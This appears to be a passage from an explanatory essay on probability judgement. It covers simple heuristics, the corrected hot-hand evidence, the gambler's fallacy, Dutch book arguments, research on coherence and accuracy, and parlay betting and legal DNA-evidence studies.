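In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and tallying are extreme forms of a Bayesian regression, reached when its starting assumptions are infinitely strong. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, where those assumptions have no influence. The versions in between, which give some information less weight but do not ignore it, predicted best in all their simulations. This narrows Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that less information can be better. Ignoring information can beat relying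 on it too heavily, but reducing its weight appropriately did better still in these simulations.

Take-the-best can be useful without being the most accurate rule, since someone in a hurry may accept losing a point or two of accuracy. It therefore matters how often it comes close. In 2013 Özgür Şimşek looked in 51 real data sets for conditions that favour simple rules. One condition is that each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Another, called dominance, is that one option is at least as good as the other on every cue. These conditions were common, and simple rules could match, and occasionally exceed, the accuracy of a rule that weighs and adds all the cues.

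If one city is level or ahead on every cue, take-the-best, tallying and any sensible weighting of the cues will all choose it. This dominance helps anyone who uses a heuristic, but a high score on such pairs is evidence that the problems were easy, and we can't learn much from them about which heuristic is best.

The ranking also depends on how many cases there are to learn from. In 2015, Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann compared methods on 63 data sets and found that tallying was substantially better than the others when there were very few cases. Someone who has seen only a few cases may have too little evidence to know which reason is best.

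### Heads after heads

In some tests of human judgement, researchers used the wrong standard. The best-known example concerns the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. On average, 5/12 of the results written down will be heads, though nearly everyone says half. This is the average of the shares in the six of the eight equally likely sequences where at least one result is written down.

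| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six sequences have a share, and the average of the six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42%.

The flips are still independent. The table contains eight flips that follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average of the shares is below one half because each sequence counts once, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail. Heads that follow heads tend to be concentrated in a few sequences, and the average gives those sequences too little weight.

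Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that in any coin-flip sequence of fixed length, the expected share of heads right after a streak of heads is lower than the coin's probability of heads, and that the gap grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 35%.

Someone offers you a ticket for $5. You flip a coin four times and write down each flip that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips you wrote down are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or you wrote nothing down, you start again. The ticket is worth only $4, although $5 looks fair, because four sequences win and six lose.

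### The hot hand in basketball

Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky made this mistake in 1985. In their controlled test, 26 players from Cornell University each took up to 100 shots from a distance at which they would score about half the time. The players scored 49% of the time after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion.

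Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had found that the Cornell players shot 4 percentage points better after three hits than after three misses, and had compared that difference with zero. But a player with a 50% chance on each of 100 shots should, on average, do about 8 points worse after three hits than after three misses when the difference is measured this way. The Cornell players were therefore about 12 points above what chance predicts. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the correction separately for each player and got a difference of 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. The gap between the best and the median three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 points. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players for whom the comparison was possible did better after hits.

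The same correction changed the results of other controlled tests. In a close replication of the original with only 40 shots per player, it changed the difference from −2 points to +18. The corrected difference was 8 points in 28 years of data from the professional league's three-point contest, and 7 and 4 points in two experiments with many more shots per player.

These averages don't show how many players have a hot hand. David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano, in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019), argue that measuring it usefully in individual players would take far more data. When they allowed for the number of players tested in the Cornell data, only one shooter's record was clearly inconsistent with chance. A hot hand is even harder to detect in real games, because defenders pay more attention to a player who has just scored. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?*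 (2017), which takes account of Miller and Sanjurjo's correction, examined a full season of Golden State Warriors games and only rarely found signs of a hot hand in the team's star players.

Belief in the hot hand could also be right about the direction of the effect and wrong about its size. In 1985, Gilovich and colleagues asked basketball fans about a player who normally makes half his shots. The fans expected him to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss, a gap of 19 points. In the Cornell data, the corrected gap was about 5 points, even after two hits or misses in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo reply that such figures understate the hot hand, because a player can make two shots in a row by luck without being "hot". That is a good reason to think that truly hot players improve by more than 5 points, but it doesn't justify the fans' estimates, which were for a player who had just made a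 shot, whether or not he was hot.

The reanalysis overturns the best-known evidence that the hot hand is an illusion, but it does not show that fans judge hot hands accurately.

### Tails after three heads

Gamblers often think a streak is due to end, so after three heads they expect tails. This error is called the gambler's fallacy. Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued in 2009 that a related intuition is correct for anyone who sees a limited number of flips.

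People tend to think that HHT is more likely than HHH. In three flips, the two are equally likely, but in four flips, 4 of the 16 possible sequences contain HHT and only 3 contain HHH. The difference grows with longer strings. A string of 20 flips has about a 75% chance of containing HHHT, but only about a 48% chance of containing HHHH. On average, it takes 8 flips for HHT to turn up and 14 for HHH.

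Gigerenzer takes this as a sign that people's intuitions are finely tuned to what they see. He also turns it into a bet in which you win $100 if 20 flips contain HHHH and lose $100 if they contain HHHT. Someone who believes the two strings are equally likely will accept the bet as fair and lose money in the long run.

The advantage comes from overlaps, as it did with the basketball players. Across the 16 possible sequences of four flips, HHH and HHT each occur four times. But HHHH contains HHH twice, so HHH appears in only three sequences, while HHT appears in four. In 2010, Yanlong Sun and Hongbin Wang distinguished how often a pattern occurs from how long one has to wait for it. If Gigerenzer's bet paid out for every occurrence, it would be exactly fair, since each string in the bet occurs on average 17/16 times in 20 flips.

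By Hahn and Warren's argument, therefore, people who say they are more likely to come across HHHT than HHHH are not making a mistake. The argument could also help explain why the fallacy persists despite experience. Miller and Sanjurjo propose that people who watch many short sequences and remember the share of heads after a head in each, without noticing how many flips that share is based on, would come to believe that tails usually follow heads.

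Gigerenzer agrees that a gambler who has just seen three heads in a row and expects tails is making a mistake. Only the next flip decides between HHHH and HHHT, and it is as likely to be heads as tails.

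## What breaking probability rules costs

Supporters of the three views of probability judgement can all accept that people's probabilities often contradict one another and still disagree about whether this does any harm. Gigerenzer thinks a contradiction matters only if it leads to worse results. The oldest argument that contradictions do harm is that they can cost people money.

### The Dutch book argument

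A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used the idea to argue that probabilities should obey the rules. The argument has four premises:

1. A person's probability for a statement is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. At that price they will either buy the ticket or sell it.
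2. Someone who considers each of several bets fair will accept all of them together.
3. If the prices break the rules of probability, some set of these bets is certain to lose.
4. It is irrational to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

Suppose someone's fair price is 22 cents for the ticket on "feminist bank teller" and 5 cents for the ticket on "bank teller". An opponent sells them the first ticket for 22 cents and buys the second from them for 5 cents, which leaves the person 17 cents down.

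| Linda is | Their ticket pays | They owe | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a bank teller | 0 | 0 | −$0.17 |
| a bank teller but not a feminist | 0 | $1 | −$1.17 |
| a feminist bank teller | $1 | $1 | −$0.17 |

The opponent needs to know the two prices but nothing about Linda. The third premise is a theorem. Cruz (2022) notes that the converse also holds, so nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the rules.

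Critics attack the first two premises. Nobody has to bet, and a stranger who is eager to trade in both tickets is a good reason not to. People may also want more for selling a ticket than they would pay for it. If this person refused to sell the "bank teller" ticket for less than 30 cents, the certain loss would disappear. And someone who considers each bet fair might refuse the pair, because seeing the bets together exposes the mistake. (Most people did not notice the mistake about Linda when both statements were on one list, however.)

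Defenders answer that such prices are a mistake even if nobody exploits them, and that the argument was never a prediction about bookmakers. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the mistake harms people in practice.

The certain loss is also a poor measure of how bad someone's probabilities are. The incoherent forecaster in the desert town, whose figures for rain and dry weather add up to 99%, faces a certain loss of one cent. The coherent forecaster is safe from a Dutch book, but would pay 70 cents for rain tickets worth 5 cents.

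Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give a much graver example. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. The South African government held a similar belief under President Mbeki and delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

### The search for people who lost money

Arkes and his co-authors looked for evidence that incoherence of any kind makes people worse off. They began with the "money pump", in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might keep paying indefinitely to swap one for the next. In 107 articles, they found nobody who had lost money this way.

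In a preference reversal, people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Of 1,036 articles reviewed, only four tested whether this cost people money, and they found that it did, but not for long. In one experiment, someone traded against the participants to exploit their reversals, and the share of reversals fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds.

In 2011 Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and the group thought only one deserved a closer look, an experiment by Bonini, Tentori and Osherson in which people placed imaginary bets that broke the conjunction rule.

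Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Their searches also covered choices and preferences and had little to do with probability. They used the term "Dutch book" only together with terms for the circular preferences behind money pumps. People in the trading experiments learned quickly because they lost money immediately and repeatedly. Someone who overestimates how likely events are to occur together rarely gets such clear feedback.

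Tversky and Kahneman's $25 game with the green and red die gives a direct estimate of what the conjunction fallacy costs. The shorter sequence has a 12.5% chance of appearing in the 20 rolls, so a bet on it was worth $3.12. The longer sequence, which contains the shorter one, has an 8.1% chance, so a bet on it was worth $2.02. The 65% who chose the longer sequence gave up about $1.10 each on average, a third of the value of the better bet, even with no opponent to exploit them. But people rarely face a direct choice between a combination and one of its parts.

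Checking beliefs for coherence takes time. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each. Those 3,000 beliefs form about 4.5 million pairs, and checking each pair for one second would take 156 eight-hour days, which they mistakenly give as over six years. This is a good argument against demanding that all of a person's beliefs fit together, but a weaker excuse for inconsistency between two estimates that bear on the same decision.

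### Coherence and accuracy in the same people

Coherence could also make judgements more accurate. For the person who says 5% for "bank teller" and 22% for "feminist bank teller", replacing both figures with their average, 13.5%, removes the contradiction. It also reduces the total squared error whether Linda turns out to be a feminist bank teller, some other bank teller or neither, so the correction requires no knowledge of Linda. The improvement may be small, though. If she is not a bank teller, the total falls only from 0.051 to 0.036.

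Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for a link between consistency and accuracy in the answers of 125 academics, almost all economists, who estimated the risks of prostate cancer and the reliability of the PSA blood test for it. Economists with more consistent answers were no more accurate, and the most consistent had the least accurate beliefs.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) used poker for a more sensitive test. In the most popular form of the game, the dealer turns up three cards for everyone to use. The researchers asked 45 people who had never played, 37 occasional players and 186 members of a forum for professionals how often, in 1,000 deals, the three cards would fit certain descriptions. For example, all three cards share a suit 5% of the time, exactly two do 55% of the time, and all three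 have different suits 40% of the time. People also answered matching questions about coloured balls in an urn.

The three answers in each set should add up to 100%, so the gap between their total and 100% is the certain loss from a Dutch book. Someone who said 10%, 55% and 50% would pay £1.15 for three tickets, exactly one of which pays £1, and so lose 15p.

A perfectly accurate set of answers is automatically coherent, so measuring both on the same answers would make them look related. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Of the 90 correlations, 68 were reliably positive and none was reliably negative. The experts were both more coherent and more accurate than the others.

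The link was weaker for a second measure of incoherence, the one closest to the conjunction fallacy, which counted how often people rated a narrow category as more common than a wider one that contains it. Its correlation with inaccuracy was 0.14 among novices, 0.18 among occasional players and 0.24 among experts, and only the experts' correlation was reliably above zero.

These correlations do not show that contradictions cause inaccuracy. Recent poker experience did not explain them, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that ability or effort improves both coherence and accuracy. They model this with the Bayesian Sampler, which hedges every estimate, making answers less coherent but more accurate. With β = 1, someone who draws one mental sample per question gives three answers that add up to 133% on average instead of 100%, while someone who draws ten gives answers that add up to 108%. Drawing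 more samples also makes the second person more accurate.

In a simulation of the economists' task, the same model gave a correlation of only 0.09, which a study the size of theirs would detect about one time in five. Their results are therefore weak evidence that coherence is useless and no evidence that it helps.

Forecasters can use the link between coherence and accuracy without knowing its cause. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from 58 students who judged related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. They moved each student's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, then averaged the results, giving more weight to students whose answers had needed less correction. This reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with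 a plain average.

Weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped much less. The method also worked better when students saw the related statements far apart. Collins and his co-authors explain that someone who knows about Armstrong will give matching answers even an hour later, while someone who is guessing will have forgotten their earlier guess. If so, incoherence about a fact is mostly a sign of not knowing it. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that the method also improved forecasts of sports results, the economy and American presidential elections, where nobody could have known the answer.

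### Combined bets

A sportsbook closely resembles the opponent in the Dutch book argument. Its combined bets, called parlays in America and accumulators in Britain, are bets on a conjunction, because they pay only if every chosen result, or leg, occurs.

According to the newsletter Predicted's *Do parlays pay the bills*, New Jersey sportsbooks in one recent month kept 24.2% of the money staked on parlays and 4.4% of the money staked on other bets. Much of this gap has nothing to do with misjudged probabilities. Whelan, in *The Parlay Puzzle*, explains that if the bookmaker keeps a share m of each single bet, the expected loss on a parlay with N legs is

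1 − (1 − m)^N.

With a margin of 4.4% and five legs, the average number, the loss is 20%, even for someone who knows every probability exactly and multiplies them correctly.

Misjudged probabilities may explain why people buy parlays. With five legs that each have a 50% chance, the chance of winning is 3.1%, and after the bookmaker's margin a winning dollar returns about $25.55, so a $1 bet is worth 80 cents on average. To someone who thinks the chance is 4%, it seems to be worth $1.02. People who average probabilities when they should multiply them will be much further off. In the studies Juslin cites, experienced football gamblers overpaid for combined bets. They knew the facts about football, so their mistake lay in how they combined them.

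Some bettors may enjoy a small chance of a large win. *Compounding an Edge?* (Whelan, 2026) considers another explanation, that bettors think they know better than the bookmaker. Even then, a bettor who maximises expected utility should bet separately on legs with less than a one-in-three chance, and combine at most two legs with chances between a third and a half. Five-leg parlays remain hard to explain. Bettors may also not notice the bookmaker's margin. *Supernudge* (Calford, 2024) proposes a way of quoting odds that would make it more visible, especially on combined bets.

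Kalshi, an American exchange, sells contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so its prices are probabilities in Edwards's sense. Combined contracts, introduced in late September 2025, made up more than 20% of its weekly sports trading by the start of the college basketball tournament in March 2026, according to Legal Sports Report's *Kalshi parlay volume surges but sports prediction economics still lag sportsbooks*. Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* (2026) puts ordinary bettors' losses on these contracts at $117 million in four months.

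Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, compared the prices of 12,639 of these contracts with the product of the prices of their legs. Each contract's legs were in different games, and the prices of single legs at that stage of a game matched how often teams won. The typical price equalled the product for contracts with two to four legs, but was 7% too high with eight legs, 22% with ten and 31% with eleven.

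Buyers overrating long combinations would produce this pattern, but so could fees or a charge for the seller's risk, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Moshrefi also found that contracts priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. Many of these must have had few legs, and contracts with few legs were not overpriced compared with their parts, so some of the shortfall may be due to chance over 15 days of games.

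Some Kalshi quotes break the conjunction rule. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, asked for prices on 33 pairs of results, each with one basketball game and one tennis match. In 13 cases the pair cost more than the cheaper of its two results. The worst quote was 80 cents for a pair that included a result available on its own for 14 cents. Anyone who bought the pair would have paid 66 cents more than for that single result, for a bet that could not win more often.

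These were quotes, not sales, and a trading firm that does not want the business may name an absurd price. Such a quote can stand because customers can only accept or refuse it. To profit from the contradiction, a customer would have to find a buyer for the pair at 80 cents.

### Doctors and courts

The doctors in Eddy's report had all the figures they needed to interpret a positive mammogram but combined them wrongly. Among 103 women with a positive result, they would have expected about 77 to have cancer, when only 8 would.

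Doctors also have to know the figures, which is a separate skill from following probability rules. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which more expert doctors estimated risk more accurately but were no better at avoiding the mistake of judging a narrow category more likely than the wider one that contains it.

A wrong estimate harms a patient only if it changes what someone does. Berg and colleagues found that men's beliefs about the PSA test did not explain whether they said they had taken it. They conclude that consistent beliefs may be relatively unimportant, but the result is equally strong evidence against the importance of accurate beliefs.

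Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which presenting figures differently did change decisions. In it, 27 legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and 127 advanced law students assessed two realistic rape cases with DNA evidence. They had to work out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA, and then give a verdict.

| | Correct chance: probabilities | Correct chance: natural frequencies | Guilty verdict: probabilities | Guilty verdict: natural frequencies |
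|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13% | 68% | 45% | 32% |
| Students | 1% | 44% | 55% | 33% |

The share of students who gave a guilty verdict fell by 22 percentage points when the DNA evidence was presented in a different but logically equivalent way, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain the difference. Too few professionals took part for their verdicts to show much.
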